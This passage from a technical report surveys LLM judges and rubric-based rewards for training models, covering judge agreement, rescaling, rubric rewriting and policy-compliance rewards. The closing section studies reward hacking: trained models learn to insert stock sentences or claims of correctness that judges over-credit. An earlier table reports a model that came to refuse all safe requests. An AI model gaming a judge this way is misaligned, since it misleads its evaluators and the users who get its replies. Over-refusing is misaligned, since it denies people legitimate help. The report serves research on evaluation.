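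The judges also made the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 50%, so a second judge of this kind would rarely catch such a mistake.

### What brought judges closer to people

Mukherjee's team tried several remedies on the medical answers, using three open models: Gemma 3, Aya Expanse and Sarvam-M, which specializes in Indian languages. The table gives the correlation with human scores across all four criteria, and the model columns show the best version of each method.

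| Method | Average | Sarvam-M | Gemma 3 | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.081 | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.011 |
| Human-rated examples in the prompt | 0.122 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.019 |
| Fine-tuning on human scores | 0.129 | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.098 |
| Fine-tuning, then training on human preferences | 0.132 | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.107 |
| Trained judge with examples in the prompt | – | 0.184 | – | – |

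The researchers emphasize the last row, where a trained judge also received three human-rated examples for each judgment. Its 0.184 comes from Sarvam-M alone, so it is not directly comparable to the much lower averages of 0.122 and 0.129. Sarvam-M also reached 0.184 with examples and no training. The combination has a narrower advantage in that it improved agreement on all four criteria, while examples alone left agreement on completeness roughly unchanged.

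The more useful result is that up to three examples per prompt worked better than fine-tuning on Sarvam-M and about as well on Gemma 3, even though fine-tuning used 5,683 human judgments, split between training and checking. On Aya Expanse, the examples made almost no difference and fine-tuning helped, so the better method depended on the model, as it did with the essay graders.

Fine-tuning mainly made the judges use more of the scale. Before training, the spread of their scores was 32% of the spread of human scores, and afterwards it was slightly more than 100%. Judges that had given nearly every answer full marks now gave low marks too, but often to answers that people had not marked low.

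All of these correlations are low. Even at 0.184, the judge's scores account for only about 3% of the variation in human scores (0.184² = 0.034). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends against using a judge when this share is below 20%, or a correlation of about 0.45. It is harder to say how far the judges fell short of people. Mukherjee and colleagues compare 0.184 with the 0.474 between two people, but the 0.474 is for task quality on the daily-life answers. The medical dataset doesn't record which person gave which score, so nobody can calculate how closely its raters agreed.

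### Why rescaling can't replace the examples

If human-rated examples only showed a judge how generously people score, rescaling the judge's scores would work just as well. Mukherjee's team tested this with a trained version of Sarvam-M whose scores had a correlation of 0.136 with people's. For each criterion, they fitted a straight line on some of the human-scored items and measured the correlation on the rest.

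| Human-scored items used for rescaling | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation after rescaling | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.144 |

Rescaling made the judge worse with up to 80 items, barely improved it with 160, and never came near the 0.184 reached with examples. On Gemma 3, rescaling never improved on the original scores.

Arithmetic partly explains the result. Rescaling scores on a single criterion with a straight line of positive slope leaves the correlation unchanged, so rescaling can raise the pooled correlation only by shifting one criterion's scores relative to another's. With few items, the fitted slope can even be negative, which reverses the judge's ranking. The examples, by contrast, changed which answers the judge scored above others.

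Rescaling works much better when a judge already ranks answers reasonably well and only misuses the scale. *Quantiles, Not Points* compares rescaling methods on five datasets with scores from 1 to 5. Matching the judge's score distribution to people's worked best overall and reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points. Across all methods, the median rank correlation with people stayed at 0.494 after rescaling.

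A hundred or two hundred human-scored items were usually enough. Stopping after 200 gave a median error about as low as using every available item, and stopping after 100 raised it by about 2%. For methods fitted once on a fixed set, ten times as many items reduced the error by only 4.3%. One dataset, BiGGen Bench, was difficult for every method, probably because each item has its own rubric and one formula has to cover them all. A policy with very different clauses could cause the same problem, so a developer with enough labels should fit a separate formula for each clause.

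A platform that only needs to correct an average, such as the share of replies that break a policy, may need fewer labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 per measure, chosen at random and kept separate from the items used to improve the judge. These labels can correct the estimated violation rate but won't identify which verdicts are wrong.

Rescaling does little for a judge that returns only "compliant" or "violation", because those verdicts have no scale to adjust. If the judge also returns a probability, the developer can move the cutoff. This trades missed violations against false alarms but doesn't change the ranking of replies.

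### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

When judges disagree about an item, the rubric may be unclear, so a developer might have a model rewrite the disputed clauses without collecting human labels. Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026). They preregistered their hypotheses and statistical tests, though in their own records and not in an external registry.

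They used news summaries from a dataset called SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench, and chatbot replies from a dataset called USR. The five judges were three Claude models and small models from OpenAI and Google. The procedure had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the SummEval and USR rubrics into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 general criteria served as clauses unchanged.
2. The judges applied every clause to a set of trial items, and the researchers counted how often each pair of judges disagreed.
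3. Opus rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of those in each rubric and never more than five. It saw the items that had divided the judges, along with their reasons.
4. Where possible, the researchers added examples of items that all five judges had passed or failed.

Any gain could come from rewriting clauses and adding examples, regardless of which clauses the researchers chose. Illustrations inside a criterion had already raised agreement in the experiment by Sharma's team. Han and Kim therefore made a control version, in which Opus followed the same instructions to rewrite clauses chosen at random from the rest. Each version had 23 rewritten clauses across the three datasets. If targeting the disputed clauses matters, judge agreement should rise more in the targeted version than in the control.

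| Dataset | Judge agreement (alpha), compared with the original | Judge agreement (alpha), compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, targeting increased agreement among judges. Both gains in alpha were statistically significant and above the preset minimum of 0.05. But agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau, did not detectably change. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement is still possible.

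The researchers compared the five judges' combined scores with the experts' scores, which could hide improvement in individual judges. Combining judges cancels less error as they become more alike, so if the combined score stays equally close to the experts, each judge may have moved slightly closer to them. This matters to a developer who uses only one judge, although the effect would be small here.

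The results on HealthBench and USR were null. On HealthBench, the experiment had little chance of finding an effect because the rewriting affected only 5 of the 34 criteria and 15% of the test items, and none of those five criteria received examples. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria lowered agreement by nearly as much, so the fall can't be attributed to the choice of disputed clauses.

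Rewriting randomly chosen clauses, as a control, led to slightly higher agreement with people than rewriting the disputed clauses on all three datasets, but each difference was small enough to be chance. On SummEval, tau was 0.516 with random clauses rewritten, 0.494 with disputed clauses rewritten and 0.501 with the original rubric.

The SummEval result probably occurred because the rewriting model had no evidence of what the experts meant. Suppose a clause requires a summary to include "important" information, and judges disagree about whether a death toll is important. The model can rewrite the clause to say that it is or that it isn't, and the judges will then agree, but the experts may have taken the other view. The added examples could not correct this because they came from the judges' own unanimous verdicts.

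Some unclear clauses can be fixed without human labels. Under one HealthBench criterion, a reply passes only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a trial, two judges passed a reply containing only questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply should fail, then marked the criterion as met. The intended meaning is plain, and an editor could prevent the error by rewording the criterion so that the judge doesn't have to turn a "yes" into a fail.

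### How a clearer policy can make every judge wrong

The bank from the start of the report could make the same mistake as the rewriting model. Suppose judges split over whether the reply about the index fund recommends "a specific investment", and a model changes that phrase to "a named financial product". All of the judges may then pass the reply. But if the compliance team objects to any reply that favours one choice over another, the judges who pass it will be wrong, including some who were right before the change. The bank will also have lost the disagreement that could have sent the reply to a person.

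*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics as measuring instruments and warns that "agreement is not validity". In one illustration, a judge with a vague rubric gives a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period, although the shop's policy allows only 30 days for electronics. Several judges could make the same mistake and so agree with one another.

Their own repairs used human preferences between pairs of answers. In one, they kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, which raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. In another, they rewrote criteria on which deliberately misleading answers had scored high, and the share of such answers that fooled the judge fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed (alpha was 0.531 before and 0.519 after), so a developer who tracked only agreement would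 have missed the improvement.

Disagreement between judges is still useful for finding unclear clauses. Han and Kim suggest using it this way, then using a few human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what each clause should mean. The bank's compliance team could rule on several replies on which the judges disagree, then either write its reasons into the policy or give the judges those replies as graded examples.

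A search-engine experiment in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) suggests that a few well-chosen human labels can help a judge considerably. The judges are programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised alpha by 0.096 to 0.166, and more than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The choice of passages mattered more than their number. Labels for the top three search results changed alpha by at most 0.031. According to the paper, labels help because the written guidelines don't specify where the human assessors drew the line between grades.

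People also need to check some verdicts on which judges agree. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time. A team that reviewed only disputed cases would have missed those errors.

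## Rubrics as rewards in medicine and science

In reinforcement learning, a judge's scores also change the model being judged. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If a judge model supplies the reward, the trained model learns the judge's standard, including its mistakes.

Mathematics and programming often need no judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code. That doesn't work for an open question, such as how to care for a child with a fever. Even when the answer is known, an exact check passes a correct result reached by bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that penalize such reasoning, and report that combining exact checks with rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

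The older solution for open questions is a reward model trained on comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers. The usual design, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If response A scores one point more than response B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Such a reward model is an example-calibrated judge because it learns its standard entirely from past verdicts.

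*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that on some Reddit forums the most popular comment is often the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it is often the most correct. A model trained on both learns an unknown mixture of the two standards. Its scores are also hard to interpret, because a score of −14.5 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same question. In 2025, several research groups tried written criteria instead.

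### A rubric for every question

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations. For each question, OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o turned a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, into a list of criteria. The prompt specified 7 to 20 criteria, and the average was 7.5. Each criterion is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake).

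One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous.

The researchers tested two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In the first, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

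reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.8. An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the pitfall.

The following two answers are invented. Answer A is "40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, so give 780 mEq over four hours." Answer B is "40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, but give only about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting too fast is dangerous." The table uses shortened versions of the paper's criteria.

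| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | No | No |
| Explains what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | No | No |
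| Avoids the pitfall of omitting the risk of overcorrection | 0.8 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.2. Answer A earns 1.0 ÷ 5.2 = 0.19 and answer B earns 4.2 ÷ 5.2 = 0.81.

The weighted sum ranks these two answers correctly, but it only lowers an answer's reward for failing an essential criterion. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, such an answer is invalid. If answer A also discussed the blood results and the base deficit, its reward would double to 0.38 even though it still recommended the dangerous dose.

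In the other method, the judge sees all the criteria with their labels and gives a single score from 1 to 10. It can then give a dangerous answer a 1 even if the answer meets many minor criteria. However, nobody can trace the score to particular criteria.

The wording of pitfalls may also have hurt the weighted sum. The researchers say they phrased pitfalls positively, as things to avoid. But their instructions tell the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the bicarbonate rubric's pitfall begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge that read this literally would mark it as met when an answer omits the risks, and the formula would reward the omission. A judge giving one overall score can recognize a pitfall from its label.

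### From rewards to updates

Gunjal's team used a training method called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a group has only four answers, with rewards of 0.81, 0.19, 0.50 and 0.50. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are +1.4, −1.4, 0 and 0. The update makes every word of the first answer somewhat more likely and every word of the second somewhat less likely. A separate penalty usually limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

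Because only differences within a group matter, a judge that scores every answer one point too high does no harm. Applying the same increasing linear function to all its scores, as some of the methods in earlier sections do, wouldn't change the updates. A reward needs to rank answers to the same question correctly and get the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores right.

A criterion that every answer meets also has no effect on which answers the update favours, even if it is essential. If all 16 answers apply the bicarbonate formula correctly, that criterion adds the same amount to each reward. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the human weights for evaluation but, during training, puts more weight on criteria the model can currently learn from.

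If all the answers in a group sampled for one question get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If each answer has a 10% chance of passing, all eight answers in a group will fail 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. A rubric can still separate the failed answers by giving them partial credit.

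### Scores in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with several kinds of reward, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested the trained models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The July 2025 version of the paper has a full table of scores, shown here as percentages. The question-specific rubrics in these rows are the ones GPT-4o wrote.

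| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| None (the developer's own instruction-tuned version) | 23.6 | 36.0 |
| Overall score with no guidance | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Overall score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four generic criteria, weighted sum | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Question-specific rubric, weighted sum | 29.8 | 30.3 |
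| Question-specific rubric, one overall score | 31.9 | 36.6 |

On HealthBench, a judge with a question-specific rubric produced a much better model than a judge with no guidance. A judge with only the reference answer produced an equally good model, which is not surprising, since the rubrics came from the reference answers. A judge with the four generic criteria (whether an answer is correct, complete, concise and helpful) did no better than one with no guidance.

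One overall score also worked better than the weighted sum, by 2.1 points on HealthBench with GPT-4o's rubrics and by 5.5 points with o3-mini's (31.1 against 25.6).

The science results are too noisy to rank the methods. With o3-mini's rubrics, the overall-score method reached 38.6 on GPQA-Diamond, the highest figure in the paper's table. Its lead over the reference-answer method amounts to less than two questions out of 198, and both results varied by about four points between test runs.

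The final version of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) reports relative gains over unguided scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The first version reported 28% and 13%. The GPQA-Diamond gain nearly halved between versions, which is another reason not to rely on it.

HealthBench also favors rubric-trained models because it, too, scores answers against rubrics. A model that has learned to cover as many likely criteria as it can will score well whether or not a patient would find its answers more useful. GPQA-Diamond does not have this bias, and the gain there was much smaller.

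### With and without a reference answer

In another experiment, Gunjal's team trained models on HealthBench questions and tested them on the 1,000 they had set aside. The judge gave one overall score in every row except the first, which involved no judge.

| Training signal | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall score with no guidance | 23.9 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
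| Rubrics by o3-mini, without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9 |

Here the rubrics did help, since those based on reference answers beat direct comparison with the same kind of answer by 4.2 points. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote without references matched the comparison method. A developer without expert answers could therefore do about as well as one who compares responses directly with expert answers.

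The researchers conclude that expert guidance is crucial for writing rubrics. The o3-mini results support this, but GPT-4o's rubrics reached 34.2 without references, close to the score for human-written rubrics. Within the Qwen family, the size of the model that wrote the rubrics mattered little. Without references, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 31.9 and the 72-billion-parameter version reached 32.7.

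Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since o3-mini's reference-based rubrics scored 35.9 in one comparison and 37.2 in another with what seems to be nearly the same set-up. In the second comparison, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9, removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. Having more criteria seems to matter more than weighting them carefully, at least when a judge combines them into one score.

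The team also varied the judge. The table gives the medical scores of the models trained with each one.

| Judge | With a rubric | With no guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

Rubrics helped the smallest judge most, which would be useful because a judge has to score many thousands of answers during training. But the two middle-sized judges barely benefited, so the benefit doesn't follow a simple pattern with size. The researchers also say that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but this is true only if the smallest judge is included. Without it, the scores range over 2.9 points with a rubric and 0.5 with no guidance.

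A direct test of the judges better supports the claim that rubrics help small models. The team took 3,027 good answers to health questions and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each. Rubrics made judges of every size more likely to score the good answer above the worse one, and small judges improved most. The test favors rubrics, though, because one suggested way for o3 to spoil an answer was to remove important facts or warnings, which the criteria check for.

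### Against reward models trained on comparisons

None of those baselines learned from preferences. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a comparison with one that did, on health questions. They trained another small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO on 5,000 medical questions.

For the reward models, GPT-4.1 chose the better of two answers to each question. The answers came from the model in training, from Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from both. For the rubrics, GPT-4.1 first wrote criteria from the question alone. In the refined versions, it then compared pairs of strong answers and added criteria that distinguished them. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, the developer's fully trained version of the same model.

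| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, trained on the model's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Reward model, trained on Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 28.0 |
| Reward model, trained on both | 30.7% | 30.3 |
| Rubric from the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

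A rubric written from the question alone had a lower win rate than any of the reward models and about the same HealthBench score as the better two. Rubrics outperformed the reward models only after GPT-4.1 had seen strong answers.

In one of the paper's examples, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. After comparing them, GPT-4.1 added several criteria, including one requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. If the rewards had stayed tied, GRPO would not have reinforced one answer more than the other.

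Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to concentrate on the best answers, which is that mistakes in scoring them do far more damage than mistakes in scoring the worst ones. When training penalizes drift from the original model, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor for an answer with a reward of 0.9 is about 55 times the factor for one with a reward of 0.5.

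The refined rubrics still made many such mistakes. On pairs of strong answers, they picked the same winner as GPT-4.1 in 48% to 49% of cases, up from 40% for the original rubrics. Ties counted as errors. On pairs of weaker answers, the best refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 70% of the time.

The comparison with reward models favours rubrics in a few ways. GPT-4.1 mini applied the rubrics, while the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on only 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that others have trained good reward models on up to 20 million samples. The best rubrics also drew on answers from 16 leading models, most of which were not in the reward models' training data. The reward model trained on both kinds of answer and the rubric refined with four pairs of Gemini answers are more comparable. Their win rates differ by less than a point, and the rubric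 leads by about three points on HealthBench, which favours rubrics because it is itself scored with them.

More importantly for policy compliance, this experiment uses no human verdicts. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the comparisons and picked the winners. The researchers chose this setup to avoid a mismatch between the training standard and the test. GPT-4.1 can draw on medical knowledge, such as the fact that a suspected clot needs urgent imaging, but it has no access to a company's unwritten standards. Refining a policy rubric this way therefore carries the same risk as Han and Kim's rewriting without human labels.

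### Checklists drawn from instructions

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested rubric rewards on ordinary requests to a chatbot. A large Qwen model wrote yes-or-no checklists for 130,000 instructions. For a Spanish translation, for example, the checklist covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate. The same model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce random variation. For items that code could check exactly, such as whether a word appeared, they also included a program's score in the average.

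They trained with direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. The model wrote two answers to each instruction, they used the checklist scores to pick the better one, and training made that answer more likely. For comparison, they also picked the better answers with two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the large Qwen model without a checklist.

| Test | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist |
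|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average of its four scores) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench (all requirements met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) | 42.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 |

The checklist was the only reward that improved the model on all five tests, but the paper's title overstates the results. Checklists did best on the first three tests, which measure whether an answer meets specific requirements, while Skywork did better on the last two, which measure overall quality. Each kind of reward did best on the tests most like it, as the HealthBench results would suggest.

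The reward models had also been trained on other data, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward model trained on comparisons for these instructions could do. The comparison between the large Qwen model with and without a checklist is cleaner, because the judge was the same. Results were better with the checklist on every test, by 3.4 to 8.0 points.

As in the health experiment, the best checklists were written after seeing answers. The large model looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The model trained with these checklists met all the requirements on 75.3% of FollowBench items, compared with 72.8% when the checklists were written from the instruction alone. Training with the instruction-only checklists made the model slightly worse on IFEval.

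The paper's weakest result is on safety. On a benchmark for predicting which of two answers people prefer, checklist scores were right in 71.4% of safety cases, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. A checklist drawn from a user's instruction lists what the user wants, which a safety policy often forbids. The paper doesn't propose checklists as a replacement for safety training.

### Reward models that read a criterion

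Developers can combine preference data with written criteria. Wang's team at NVIDIA trained reward models to predict whether an answer satisfies a given written criterion. The training data came from more than 7,000 annotators, who had written short comments on pairs of chatbot answers. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no verdicts for the reward models to learn from, such as "includes inline comments: no" for a piece of code.

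The researchers report that these models can outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on similar data. Their best scores were 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two tests of choosing the better answer. Accuracy on such tests is an imperfect guide to usefulness in training. Viswanathan's checklists predicted preferences less accurately than Skywork, but the model trained with them did better on three of five tests. Wang and colleagues also used their reward to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which matched or exceeded OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three general chatbot tests.

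This design should transfer better than an ordinary reward model, because a user can state a different principle without retraining. It is less clear whether the design could enforce a detailed policy. More than half of the principles were single words, such as "clarity", with no exceptions to apply. The researchers also discarded over 90% of the original principles, mostly because the other annotators hadn't raised a similar point, and dropped any that an answer only partly satisfied. This filtering makes the data cleaner, but probably removes many of the borderline cases that a compliance judge most needs to learn.

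*OpenRubrics* combines the two kinds of information differently, by having a model compare preferred and rejected answers and write the rules that distinguish them. Unlike Zhang's refinement method, it tells the model which answer was preferred. LEDGER uses labelled errors in moderation in a similar way.

### Specialists' rubrics in law and finance

Public data covers medical questions well, but usually not a company's own standards. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, set out to turn a small amount of expert judgment into a reward for such cases. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria, such as whether a rewrite keeps the user's meaning and the important names. Before training,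 they checked the judge's scores against the experts' grades.

The final reward combined this rubric with an automatic score for the documents found. Compared with a pass-or-fail reward, it improved the share of relevant results in the top three by up to 6%. The automatic score also gives partial credit, so the improvement can't be attributed to the experts' rubric alone.

The combined reward gave the model more to learn from. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward. But under the pass-or-fail reward, all eight rewrites failed in only 18% of groups, so they must all have succeeded in about 75%. Most of the groups with identical rewards therefore involved questions the model could already handle, not the hard ones that the researchers emphasize.

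The experiment also provides little evidence about finance. The researchers used general-knowledge questions, and the automatic score requires the correct answer to each one, although they describe the method as needing no such answers. A company whose questions have no known answers would have to rely more on the rubric.

Scale AI reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rubric rewards did better at a legal analysis task than GPT-4.1, a much larger model that had received no training or examples for the task. The result is useful to a company that wants a cheap specialist model, but it compares a model trained for the task with one that wasn't, so it doesn't show that rubrics were the best way to train the Qwen model. Scale AI also calls the two rubric-free baselines in *Rubrics as Rewards* "preference-based", but they were judges that gave a score with or without a reference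 answer, and neither had learned from anyone's preferences.

Zhang's team tested finance with PRBench. Experts wrote the benchmark's rubrics, but GPT-4.1 wrote the ones used in training. The base model scored 17.4. Training it to imitate strong answers raised the score to 22.2, while training with rubrics raised it to 26.9 when they were written from the question alone and to 30.2 when they were refined. Rubrics had a clear advantage over imitation, even with only 1,147 training questions.

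*Health-SCORE* (2026) argues that having experts write a rubric for every medical training question is expensive. Such rubrics also can't be reused for other questions, so the paper proposes a cheaper, reusable set of criteria. The four generic criteria in Gunjal's experiment show the risk of making criteria too general. A company policy falls between question-specific rubrics and generic criteria, since its clauses apply to every conversation but are much more specific than "correct" or "helpful".

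## Rewarding policy compliance in training, and what models exploit

A written policy can guide training as well as judging if the judge's compliance scores are used as rewards. OpenAI trained models for safety this way before other groups extended rubric rewards to medicine and science.

### From a policy to a reward

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an early method from OpenAI. Their policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and it specified which requests the assistant should answer, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy. The researchers broke the policy into short statements about a reply, such as "Response contains a short apology". A judge model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and these probabilities adjusted the reward:

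total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability) over the statements

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on people's comparisons. For each of about 6,700 requests, a model wrote one ideal reply, some flawed ones and an unacceptable one. The researchers then fitted the weights to rank the replies in that order. People labelled only 518 replies, and the researchers used these just to tune the judge's prompts, which contained examples as well as written rules.

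The table shows how members of the research team rated the trained models' replies, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, but the human ratings gave the safest model. The annotators had given too few refusals a low rating, so after a first training run the model refused every safe request in the test. After the researchers repaired the data, the model still refused about 15% of safe requests. The experiment therefore compares written rules with a flawed set of graded examples, though gaps in ratings like this one are easy to create and hard to notice.

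In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the judge reads the policy itself. A reasoning model first answers requests with the relevant policy text in its prompt and refers to that text in its reasoning. The judge filters these answers, and OpenAI trains a model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt. The same judge then supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. None of these steps requires human-labelled answers, so a developer can edit the policy and retrain without collecting new labels.

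OpenAI reports that its o1 model, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But o1 also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how other researchers have used the method to pass a stronger model's policy reasoning on to a weaker one.

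Since then, Scale AI, Huawei, the Korean telecoms company KT and several other groups have published detailed measurements of judge-based rewards, mostly with small open models.

### Why small judging errors grow in training

An evaluation grades a fixed set of replies, so a judge's errors on a few of them barely change the average score. Training on the judge's scores changes the replies, and the kinds of reply that the judge scores too highly become more common.

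Suppose the bank trains its assistant with a ten-point rubric. A reply earns 4 points for answering the question, 4 for not recommending a specific investment, and 2 for being "suitably cautious". The judge credits the vague last criterion whenever a reply contains the sentence "Investments can go down as well as up." Here are four sampled replies, with advantages calculated by the GRPO formula from the previous section:

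| Reply | Stock sentence? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains kinds of investment | Yes | 1.0 | +1.3 |
| Explains kinds of investment | No | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| "Buy the Northgate fund" | Yes | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| "Buy the Northgate fund" | No | 0.4 | −1.3 |

At this point training mostly rewards compliance, because both compliant replies score higher than both violations. But once every reply complies, their scores differ only by whether they contain the stock sentence. If half the replies contain it, their advantage is +1 and the others' is −1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores within the group, so a gap of 0.2 now determines the whole update. The assistant will learn to add the sentence even to replies about insured savings accounts, where it is misleading.

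A penalty for drifting from the original model slows this down. Suppose 1% of the original replies contained the sentence and all replies were otherwise equal. In an evaluation, the error would raise the average score by 0.002. In training with a penalty strength of 0.05, the ideal result multiplies the odds of using the sentence by e^(0.2 ÷ 0.05), or about 55, which raises its share from 1% to 36%. Halving the penalty strength raises the share to 97%. Some of the experiments below used no penalty.

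Models do learn to write such sentences. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a judge that the advice is relevant. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports high scores for answers that merely claimed to be correct. The average score fell from 0.83 when a second judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion. In 41% of groups in one run, all eight answers got full marks, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between them.

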